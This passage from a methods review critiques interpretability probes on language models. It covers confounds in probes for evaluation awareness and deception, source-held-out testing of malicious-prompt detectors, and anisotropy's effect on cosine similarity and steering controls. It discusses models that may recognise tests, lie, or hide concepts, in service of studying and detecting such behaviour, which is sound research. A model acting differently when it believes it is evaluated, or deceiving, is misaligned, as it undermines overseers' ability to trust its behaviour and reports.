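Minimal pairs and natural datasets can be combined by building the probe from pairs and testing it on real prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs in which the same task appears once with a remark that the model is talking to a real user and once with a remark that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Their probe is the average difference between the two activations at the last token:

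$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}})-a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

They scaled $v$ to length 1 and scored each test prompt by its projection onto it. The test set contained 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length. They consider it unlikely that such features dominate the probe, since the pairs hold them fixed. That is a good argument about how the direction was built, but it doesn't cover the score. The difference between the average scores of the two test sets is

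$$\bar s_{\text{WildChat}}-\bar s_{\text{MASK}}=\hat v\cdot(\mu_{\text{WildChat}}-\mu_{\text{MASK}})$$

where $\hat v$ is the scaled direction and each $\mu$ is the average activation of a test set. The difference in the brackets includes topic, style and length along with anything the model represents about being tested. Matching the pairs keeps topic from influencing $v$ during training, but it doesn't make $v$ perpendicular to the directions that encode topic. MASK prompts often ask the model to play a spokesperson or a manager under pressure, for example, and "evaluator" may be closer to such roles than "user" is.

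The results show signs of this. The AUROC falls below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, and the headline figure comes from each model's best layer. In Nemotron, the largest model, the last-token probe reaches about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stays near chance in later ones. Averaged over tokens, its middle layers give an AUROC of about 0.3, so the probe tends to place MASK on the side of real use. Heidari and colleagues describe the separation as real but its sign as "benchmark-dependent". A direction that represented evaluation should put all benchmarks on the same side. They checked that random directions stay near chance, but that doesn't identify what the trained direction detects.

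A crossed test set would make the study much stronger. Devbunova's four cells are public, and scoring them with the 16-pair direction would show whether that direction separates tests from requests within each format.

### Tests that reverse the cue

Transfer to a new dataset is most informative when the researcher knows whether the suspected cue is absent or reversed there. A probe that relies on the cue should fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 if the cue is absent and well below 0.5 if it is reversed. The second result occurred when Garg took a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements. A probe that detects the state should do well in both cases.

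The reversal was unplanned in one test of deception probes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on honest and deceptive replies and tested them on several kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one test set, the model answers questions about whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task, and a reply counts as deceptive if the model denies knowledge that it has. Five types of probe have an AUROC of 0.12 to 0.19 on this set. They separate the replies but rank them in the wrong order, so flipping their outputs would give 0.81 to 0.88. A probe trained on the same test set reaches 0.94 to 0.95, although it reads a follow-up question instead of the reply.

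Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication as the inverse of a false denial under safety pressure. A surface cue could also produce the inversion. The deceptive replies in this set are denials, and the honest ones presumably admit the knowledge, so a probe that had learned to associate lying with confident claims would rank the honest replies as more deceptive. On Gemma-2-27B, the same five types of probe score between 0.35 and 0.54, so the inversion is not general across language models. A text-only classifier with the same training and test data could help decide between the two explanations. If it also scored far below 0.5, surface cues would be enough to explain the inversion.

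### Regressing the confound out of the activations

Instead of changing the data, a researcher can try to subtract the confound. She fits a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the activation $h_i$ from the suspected feature $z_i$, such as prompt length, and trains the probe on what the regression leaves unexplained:

$$r_i=h_i-\hat h(z_i)$$

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the prompt's activations to predict whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe has an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that uses only prompt length. After length is linearly removed from every coordinate, the probe still reaches 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the probe's success, though other features of the prompt, such as the topic of the task, might explain more.

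A simplified case shows when the method fails. Suppose a coordinate of the activation encodes both the label $y$ and the confound $z$, so that $h=ay+bz+\varepsilon$, where ε is unrelated noise. Let both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. A regression on $z$ alone assigns to $z$ everything that it can predict, including its share of the label, so the slope is $b+a\rho$ and the residual is

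$$r=a(y-\rho z)+\varepsilon$$

The regression removes the confound's contribution $bz$, but it also reduces the variance due to the label from $a^2$ to $a^2(1-\rho^2)$. In the imaginary dataset where 95% of benchmark questions are long and 95% of user messages are short, ρ is 0.9, so only 19% of that variance remains. If ρ is 1, none remains, however strongly the model represents the label.

### The reasoning-mode probe

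That extreme case occurred when Sahoo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). For each type, they took 250 problems from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. Their last-token probe reached 100% accuracy at layer 32. None of 5,000 shuffles of the labels matched that accuracy, so it was not due to chance.

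A probe for the source benchmark also reaches 100%, because the two sets of labels differ only in name. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to remove three features from the activations: the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format entirely explains the separation.

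But the drop was guaranteed. The source is one of the removed features, and it coincides with the label. A regression on the source subtracts from every activation the average of its benchmark, which is also the average of its type of reasoning. The residuals in each class then sum to zero. A logistic probe that starts with all its weights at zero gives each class a probability of 1/3, and the gradient of its loss for the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ is

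$$\sum_i\left(\tfrac13-\mathbb 1[y_i=k]\right)r_i=\tfrac13\sum_i r_i-\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}r_i=0$$

where $\mathbb 1[y_i=k]$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum, and the best the probe can do is guess. (The ridge penalty and cross-validation make this approximate.) Even if Qwen3-14B had one neuron for each type of reasoning, the regression would remove the differences between their averages and the accuracy would still be about 33%. The result is the same whether or not the model represents types of reasoning, so it is no evidence either way.

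Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source among the variables they regress out may remove genuine signal, and they propose to remove only option count and response length in future work. But αNLI problems have two options and all the others have four, so option count identifies abduction perfectly, and regressing it out would still remove the average difference between abduction and the rest. Removing response length could also remove a consequence of the state under study, because a model that reasons differently about different problems may well write answers of different lengths.

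The paper's reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier using only option count is probably wrong. With two options the answer is always abduction, so the classifier can get all 250 of those items right. With four options it can guess deduction every time and get another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. The reported figure is what a constant guess achieves, and the higher figure would have supported the paper's case better.

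Even without the regression, the original interpretation is doubtful because each type of reasoning has its own benchmark. The probe could reach 100% accuracy by recognizing LogiQA rather than by reading a representation of deduction. When Sahoo and colleagues compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy stayed near 100%, so the probe can also use differences other than option count, such as vocabulary and subject.

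They also offer two pieces of evidence that the model reasons the same way about all three kinds of problem. First, they compared its written reasoning with handwritten descriptions of each type, using the similarity of activations, which is a crude measure. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. Second, in a test on at most 15 problems, steering the model from one type towards another corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. Both results are compatible with one shared strategy, but the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

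Regression can also remove too little. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) used regression to remove six simple features of the prompt, including its token count. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, up to 92 places in a model gave statistically significant probe results before this adjustment, and none did after it. On MMLU, significant results remained in four of five models. These results may still depend on surface features, because a classifier could still identify which of 16 tasks a prompt came from, with a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across classes) of 0.77 to 0.96, where chance is about 0.06. The paper calls the adjustment partial. Linear regression can also leave a nonlinear trace of the features it removes.

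Regression can separate two variables only to the extent that they vary independently in the data. A researcher can check this before training a probe by tabulating the label against each suspected surface feature. If some combinations have no examples, she needs new examples that fill the gaps, because adjusting the activations cannot substitute for them.

### Holding out whole sources

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions in emails, on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can often get the label right by recognising the dataset. Fomin measured how much higher probes score under ordinary cross-validation than when each dataset in turn is left out of training and used for testing.

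| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. For Llama, accuracy falls from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A probe on Llama detects 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detects none.

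Not all of the gap is due to shortcuts, because a new dataset may also contain new kinds of attack. Fomin identified and removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but the AUROC hardly changed, and he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He also tried to remove the source from the activations by projecting out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, an operation closely related to regressing out the source. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. Directions that identify the source evidently also carry information about malice, so removing them discards some of that information even when source and label don't coincide completely.

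Depending on the experiment, the source may be the template of a prompt, the model that wrote a transcript, or even the model under study. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, identifies and corrects a confound from the identity of the model that generated each transcript. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is an example of the last case. It probes a model and 20 fine-tuned copies of it, with four copies trained to hide each of five concepts. The probes identify the hidden concept (or its absence) with over 98% accuracy, but the paper acknowledges that they may be recognising the individual copies, since every copy contributes to both training and test data. A fairer split would train on three copies for each concept and test on the fourth.

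Such a split requires at least two sources for every label. Devbunova's data would allow it for benchmark questions, for example by leaving out GSM8K, but not for free-text tests, which all come from MuTual. It is impossible in the reasoning-mode dataset, because without LogiQA the probe would have no examples of deduction to learn from.

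## Anisotropy and what it distorts

A researcher can misread the geometry of the activations even when the dataset has no surface confounds. Many claims about internal states rest on how similar two activations are, or on a meaningful direction having a larger effect than a random one. Both comparisons depend on how the activations are spread across the directions of activation space.

The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

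$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. If activations with 4,096 dimensions pointed in all directions equally often, the cosine of a random pair would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 would then be overwhelming evidence of a relationship. But in real models, the activations for unrelated inputs often have cosines above 0.9.

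### A shared vector

Suppose every activation is the sum of a vector of length 3, which is the same for all inputs, and a part of its own, of length 1, at right angles to the shared vector. Each activation then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10. If $c$ is the cosine between the own parts of two inputs, the cosine between their full activations is

$$\frac{9+c}{10}$$

Unrelated inputs ($c=0$) have a cosine of 0.90. Inputs whose own parts have a cosine of 0.5 reach 0.95, and inputs whose own parts are exact opposites have 0.80. The range from −1 to 1 becomes 0.80 to 1. In this example, if the average activations for true and false statements have a cosine of 0.80, they differ in direction as much as they can, although the high value might suggest that the model barely distinguishes them.

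### Measuring the shared direction

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, use the two most common measures of anisotropy. One is the average cosine over many random pairs of inputs. The other is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations:

$$\text{MNR}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac1M\sum_i h_i\right\rVert}{\frac1M\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

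Both are close to 1 if a shared direction dominates. To see how they are related, scale every activation to length 1, so that the cosine of two activations is simply their dot product. Let $u$ and $v$ be two independent draws from these unit vectors, and $m$ their mean. Because the draws are independent, the expected product of two coordinates is the product of their expectations:

$$\mathbb E[u\cdot v]=\sum_k\mathbb E[u_k]\,\mathbb E[v_k]=\lVert m\rVert^2$$

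The expected cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean unit vector. In the example above, if the own parts average to zero, the mean unit vector has length 3/√10, so the expected cosine is 0.9.

For unit vectors, the mean-norm ratio is the length of $m$, so the random-pair cosine is the square of that ratio. The same should hold roughly for raw activations of similar length. The ranges that Diera and colleagues report across the layers of three code models fit this closely. The last column shows the squares of their mean-norm ratios.

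| Model | Random-pair cosine | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

The second measure, the mean-norm ratio, adds almost nothing here and can be misleading if a few activations are much longer than the rest. For example, 99 vectors of length 1 in random directions and one vector of length 1,000 have a mean-norm ratio of 0.91, although a typical pair has a cosine near 0.

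### Current models

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports random-pair cosines for ten models, using pairs of English questions with unrelated answers. The lowest value is 0.79, for Aya-Expanse-8B. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models have values of 0.87 and 0.88, and five Qwen models range from 0.91 to 0.98. All the inputs were factual questions in the same language, so part of the similarity may be genuine, and more varied texts might give lower values.

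The most extreme figure comes from Mamba, which is not a transformer. Mamba reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state with each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) compared Mamba-130M's states at the end of ten unrelated sentences and found an average cosine of 0.9999, or an angle of about 0.8 degrees. When they averaged the model's outputs over all tokens in each sentence instead, the mean cosine was 0.453.

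They conclude that the raw state is anisotropic, not the model as a whole. But on 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark, the averaged outputs also have a mean cosine of 0.9966, against 0.9992 for the final state. Many STS-B pairs have similar meanings, which may explain some of the rise. Still, the large contrast between the two may depend on the ten sentences used.

### A few dominant dimensions

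A high cosine similarity between random pairs indicates a shared mean vector. Even when the mean is zero, similarities can be distorted if a few dimensions dominate the differences between inputs, and the random-pair cosine doesn't show whether they do.

If the first coordinate of each activation is either +10 or −10, equally often, and 100 further coordinates vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the random-pair cosine averages 0. But the first coordinate contributes about half of each vector's squared length, so the cosine of an individual pair is near 0.5 if the first coordinates have the same sign and near −0.5 if they don't, with only small variation from the other 100 coordinates.

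*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports a second measure, IsoScore, alongside the average cosine. It cites Rudman and colleagues (2022), who define isotropy as an even spread of variance over all dimensions and argue that the average cosine doesn't capture this. IsoScore is 1 when the spread is perfectly even, and adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the score. So a model can look isotropic on one measure and severely anisotropic on the other.

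In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show that two models with the same average cosine can differ greatly. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most around their mean, and counted how many directions account for 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B-Base both have 4,096 dimensions and an average random-pair cosine of 0.99, but the count is 3,477 for OPT and two for Qwen3. Subtracting the mean would remove most of the problem in OPT. In Qwen3, cosines would still depend almost entirely on two directions, so a researcher would also have to rescale or remove those.

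The highest-variance directions don't always contain what the researcher is looking for. Holmström and colleagues trained regularised linear probes to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, probes restricted to the directions with 98% of the variance perform at chance, while probes on the directions with the remaining 2% reach 96 to 99% accuracy.

A published measure of how far languages share representations keeps only the high-variance directions. It fits one cluster per language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. In Qwen3-8B, the measure discards nearly everything that distinguishes the languages, so the model's score of 0.90 is weak evidence of strong sharing. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model with its variance spread over 1,702 directions, scores 0.03, the same as the mainly English OPT-6.7B. Yet after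 training on English tasks, XGLM does much better than OPT in other languages (0.55 against 0.41 on average).

### Where anisotropy comes from

Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a large shared mean and a few dominant directions in older, context-independent word vectors. Removing the mean and these directions improved the vectors on tests of word similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, showed that the activations of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, so even randomly chosen words look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three dimensions often dominate similarity measures in such models but are not the ones that matter most for the models' behaviour.

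One early explanation attributed anisotropy to rare words. A language model learns by raising the score of the correct next token and lowering the scores of all the others. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps pushing their embeddings in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that this can't be the whole cause, because anisotropy also occurs in models that read characters or bytes and have no rare subwords. In the speech models they tested, the average cosine is at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers are anisotropic in some layers, although one (MiT) is close to isotropic and another (ViT) has low cosines throughout. Most convolutional networks, which don't use attention, are isotropic.

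They suspect that attention itself causes anisotropy. To concentrate on a few tokens, attention needs some large scores, and each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. When they added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the scores moved away from zero and attention became more concentrated. In checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key also drift along a common axis during training as attention sharpens. This fits the hypothesis that training favours sharp attention and produces anisotropy as a by-product, but it doesn't establish which causes which. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), acknowledges that the experiment on untrained layers leaves out training dynamics.

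In their reply, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, although these are ordinary transformers trained to predict the next token. If "inherent" means unavoidable, these counterexamples show that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers, and MiT was earlier evidence for the same conclusion. They do not refute the weaker claim that transformers tend to become anisotropic.

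Training can also change how anisotropic a given architecture is. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied Llama models after further training in which each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. After this training, the vectors of random words were more similar to each other in all layers. The change in attention and the extra training came together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

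Godey and colleagues also report that in some models the average cosine doesn't correlate, across layers, with the length of the average activation. They infer that anisotropy doesn't always come from a drift in a shared direction. But a high average cosine always means that the unit vectors have a long mean, by the identity derived above. Their test used the mean of the raw activations, whose length also grows when all activations get longer, so differences in activation length between layers can hide the relationship.

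### What reaches a linear probe

Anisotropy affects probes much less than it affects cosines. Suppose someone replaces every activation $h$ with $h'=Ah+c$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ any fixed vector. A probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has an exact counterpart on the new activations:

$$w\cdot h+b=w'\cdot h'+b',\qquad w'=A^{-\top}w,\qquad b'=b-w'\cdot c$$

Shifting the activations, or stretching or squeezing some of their dimensions, does not change which predictions the probe can make. If the probe has no penalty and its training loss has a unique minimum, its fitted predictions also stay the same.

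A penalty on large weights changes this for stretching but not for shifting. Adding a shared vector changes only the bias, not $w$, so it has no effect if the penalty applies only to the weights, as in the grammaticality probe described earlier. (Some software also penalises the bias, and some probes have no bias term.) Dominant dimensions matter because a probe can use them with small weights. If two cues predict the label equally well, a penalised probe relies mostly on the one in the high-variance dimension. The language probes of Holmström and colleagues show that a penalty doesn't necessarily prevent a probe from using low-variance dimensions.

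Anisotropy can also affect a probe through optimisation. In the shared-vector example, suppose the activations' own parts are spread evenly over the remaining 4,095 dimensions. The average squared activation is then 9 along the shared direction and 1/4,095 along each of the others, a ratio of about 37,000. Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it may need tens of thousands of steps to learn anything from the rest. Subtracting the mean first removes the problem in this example. When there are more dimensions than training examples, an unpenalised probe also has many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and the one it reaches depends on the geometry of the activations.

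Such a failure can look like missing information. Wagh and Singh trained a small neural probe on Mamba's final state to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard test set. It classified all 1,043 validation sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that weren't. They attribute this to the states being nearly identical, which leaves the probe nothing to learn from. But the same type of probe on the same kind of state reaches 79.0% on SST-2, a sentiment task where always guessing the same class would score about 51%, so the small differences between states contain usable information. The CoLA probe may have failed because grammaticality is harder to read from those differences, or because training never found the right direction.

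### Cosines that follow length

Raw cosines are exposed to both the shared mean and the dominant dimensions, and averaging over tokens adds a dependence on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging preserves μ and shrinks the noise, so longer texts lie closer to the shared direction. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

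$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

The simulation uses random vectors with $d$ = 4,096, σ = 1 and a μ of length 10, so ρ is about 41. The formula gives 0.55 for texts of 100 and 30 tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, even though the texts are random vectors with no content.

Mitra and Kumar say the effect grows with anisotropy, but in their formula it vanishes at both extremes. If the shared vector dominates, all cosines are close to 1 at any length, and if there is no shared vector, they are all close to 0. The formula is also only a rough guide, because tokens in a real text aren't independent.

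Length still matters a great deal. Mitra and Kumar tested some researchers' conclusion that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like form, which was based on activations for the same program being unusually close to those of its Python version. On 164 problems with solutions in four languages, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52 to 75% of the variance in closeness to Python across four models. Diera and colleagues found a similar dependence on length when they compared code in 11 languages with English descriptions of the problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a language's average code length and its similarity to English reached an absolute value of 0.96 at one layer.

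Using another similarity measure can reverse the conclusion. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities within two sets of activations. When Mitra and Kumar switched to CKA for CodeLlama-7B, the standardised coefficient of the length ratio went from +0.86 to −0.37. But CKA is not necessarily the correct measure. High-variance dimensions strongly influence it, and Holmström and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished their 21 models and did not predict how well the models transfer between languages.

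### Nearest anchors

Some studies use cosines only to find which of several reference vectors, or anchors, is closest to an activation. A shared vector raises all the cosines, but it doesn't change which anchor is closest if the remaining parts of the anchors are equal in length and at right angles to the shared vector.

Otherwise the shared vector can change which anchor has the highest cosine with an input. Suppose an input from the shared-vector example is compared with two anchors. Anchor A's own part has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the input's own part. Anchor B's own part has length 0.2 and a cosine of 0 with the input's own part. The raw cosines are 0.930 for A and 0.947 for B, so the input is assigned to B even though they have only the shared vector in common. Averages over long texts or many examples tend to have short own parts, so inputs can be assigned to an anchor because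 it was built from more material, regardless of its meaning.

Park and colleagues studied questions that mix two languages by comparing each one with two anchors, its English version and its version in the other language. Their score is the cosine with the English anchor minus the cosine with the other-language anchor. To correct for anisotropy, they subtract the random-pair cosine from both and divide by one minus that cosine. The subtraction cancels out in the difference, and the division can't change its sign, so a question that is nearer the wrong anchor by raw cosine is still nearer it after the correction. Their main finding, that mixed questions with English grammar score higher than those with the other language's grammar (+0.246 against −0.320 on average), is less vulnerable to anisotropy because both kinds of question are compared with anchors built in the same way.

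Nearest-neighbour results can also be robust to anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues computed how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages, before and after subtracting the mean activation. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.003 on average across their models, even though random pairs had cosines of 0.86 to 0.99.

### Comparisons with random directions

A random direction is a very weak baseline in an anisotropic space because it is nearly at right angles to almost any activation. In the shared-vector example, two unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.90, while a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine within 0.03 of zero with either of them. Their similarity would be more than 50 standard deviations above chance if measured against random vectors.

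Steering experiments have a related problem, because a random direction may miss the parts of the space that a model uses. Park and colleagues tried to improve answers to mixed-language questions by moving the activations of the non-English tokens towards the average activation of the English tokens in the same question. They scored Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers from 0 to 100 by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

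| Intervention | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 |
| Random direction of matched length | 8.18 |
| Average from shuffled or unrelated inputs | 8.65 |
| English average from the same question | 8.75 |

The full method beats the random direction by 0.57 points but the unrelated average by only 0.10, which may well be noise. About 95% of the improvement over no intervention therefore doesn't depend on using the right question. Real averages contain the shared vector and vary along the dimensions that dominate the model's activations, and either could explain why an unrelated one works so well. An unrelated average may also encode that its tokens are English, which would be a meaningful effect but not specific to the question. The comparison with a random direction can't distinguish between these explanations.

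## Controls matched to the geometry

The unrelated average was a more informative control for Park and colleagues than the random direction because it had the geometry of real activations. Such a control is a matched null, a set of random pairs or directions that share the activations' geometry but not the claimed meaning. For cosines, researchers can use pairs of unrelated texts as the null. They can also transform the activations until those of unrelated texts are no longer similar. For directions, researchers can draw random ones in at least four ways, and a result that stands out against one kind may be ordinary against another.

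### Random-pair correction

Let $s$ be the cosine of interest and μ the average cosine of unrelated pairs. The corrected value is

$$\tilde s=\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

With a baseline μ of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5 and a cosine of 0.80 becomes −1. In the shared-vector example, these corrected values equal the cosines between the inputs' own parts. A corrected value of 0 means that two inputs are no more similar than unrelated ones, and 1 still means that they have the same direction. The lowest possible value at this baseline is −19 instead of −1.

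The baseline has to come from the same model, layer and reading position as the cosine it corrects. Park and colleagues estimated it separately for each layer. With their average μ for each model, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes +0.76 in Aya-Expanse-8B (μ = 0.79) and −1.39 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (μ = 0.98). Dividing by 1 − μ also magnifies errors, by a factor of about 5 in Aya and 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the correction can exaggerate differences in lower layers where μ is close to 1, Park and colleagues plotted their layer-by-layer results with uncorrected values.

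The unrelated pairs should also resemble the tested pair in everything except the claimed relation, including length. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, a 100-token text and a 30-token text have an expected cosine of 0.55. Correcting this by the baseline for two 100-token texts (0.71) gives about −0.55, although none of the texts has any content.

Language probably matters too. For questions that mix English with Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra, Park and colleagues report an average score of +4.40 when the grammar is English. This score is the corrected cosine with the English version minus the corrected cosine with the Toba Batak version. The first can't exceed 1, so the second must average −3.4 or less. The mixed questions are far less similar to their Toba Batak versions than two random English questions are to each other. A baseline built only from English pairs is evidently a poor match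 for this comparison. Pairs of unrelated questions, one in each language, would make a better baseline.

### Centring

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every activation before computing cosines. Unlike the random-pair correction, it can change how the cosines rank, as it does in the earlier example with an input and two anchors.

| | Anchor A | Anchor B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.93 | 0.95 |
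| After random-pair correction | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| After centring | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The average should come from a large reference set, separate from the few vectors under comparison. Suppose a researcher computes the mean activation for each of $n$ emotions and then subtracts the mean of those means. The resulting vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ sum to zero. If they all have length $r$, then

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i v_i\Big\rVert^2=nr^2+\sum_{i\ne j}v_i\cdot v_j$$

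The last sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, so the average cosine between two of the vectors is $-1/(n-1)$. That is −0.11 for ten emotions, −0.5 for three and −1 for two.

With two classes, subtracting the average of the two class means from each one always gives vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. This happens with true and false statements, but also with statements about cats and statements about trains. If the classes differ in size and the researcher subtracts the average over all examples, the vectors differ in length but still point in opposite directions. Testing whether a model represents joy and sadness as opposites therefore requires subtracting a mean from other data, such as neutral sentences.

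A reference set can also differ too much from the emotion prompts. If every emotion prompt uses a template that the reference texts lack, the template's contribution remains after the subtraction and makes all the emotion vectors look alike. The reference texts should use the same template with different content.

Differences between activations don't need centring, because the shared vector cancels. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that produce both text and images. For concepts such as happy versus sad, they averaged the differences within 100 pairs of texts, and did the same with pairs of images. Text and image activations lie in separate regions, but the resulting vectors that transfer well between text and images tend to point in similar directions. A mean shared by all texts or all images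 can't explain this similarity. Dominant dimensions still could, because subtraction doesn't remove them. The natural null is therefore the cosine between the text vector for one concept and the image vector for another.

### Removing components

If a few directions hold most of the variance, centring isn't enough, and the researcher can remove those directions as well. Let the columns of $U_k$ be the top $k$ principal directions, each of length 1, and $\bar h$ the average activation:

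$$h'=(I-U_kU_k^\top)(h-\bar h)$$

In the earlier example, with one coordinate at ±10 and 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, removing one direction is enough. The cosines of unrelated pairs were near 0.5 or −0.5, and after the removal they scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

But a removed component may carry the very state under study. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a protocol for auditing steering experiments, report a number from which one can estimate how much would be lost. They built a direction for resisting sycophancy from 128 pairs of activations in Qwen3-14B, then drew 320 random directions within the space of the top eight principal components. The cosines between these draws and the tested direction had a standard deviation of 0.338. For a tested direction $w$ of length 1, theory gives

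$$\operatorname{Var}(\cos)=\frac{\lVert U_k^\top w\rVert^2}{k}$$

so the share of the direction's squared length that lies in the top eight components is about 8 × 0.338², or 0.91. Removing those components to correct for anisotropy would have removed most of a direction that changes the model's answers when added to its activations. In the Qwen3 model studied by Holmström and colleagues, by contrast, the information about language was in the 2% of variance that such a procedure would leave behind.

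The researcher should estimate the components on unrelated text. In a dataset that is half honest and half deceptive, the difference between the classes may be one of the largest sources of variation, and the procedure would then remove it along with the background. Reporting results for several values of $k$ also helps, as does testing whether a probe can predict the label from the removed part alone.

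### Whitening

Whitening keeps every direction but rescales the activations so that all directions have the same variance. With $C$ as the covariance matrix of the activations,

$$z=C^{-1/2}(h-\bar h)$$

After whitening, the cosines of unrelated pairs cluster around 0, as they would in an isotropic space. But whitening also amplifies directions in which the activations hardly vary. It scales up a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by a factor of 100, whether that direction holds a subtle signal or rounding error.

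Whitening also needs many more examples than dimensions. Suppose a researcher whitens 1,000 sentence vectors with 4,096 dimensions, using their own covariance. The matrix isn't invertible, so she rescales only the 999 directions in which the vectors vary, as software often does automatically with a pseudoinverse. Unless the vectors are degenerate, every pair then has a cosine of exactly −1/999, because 1,000 points can have equal variance in 999 directions only if they are all equally far apart. A sentence is then no closer to its paraphrase than to an unrelated sentence. Estimating $C$ from a much larger set of other texts avoids this. Adding a small constant to all the variances before inverting also helps, but the constant then determines how much the low-variance directions count.

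### Four families of random directions

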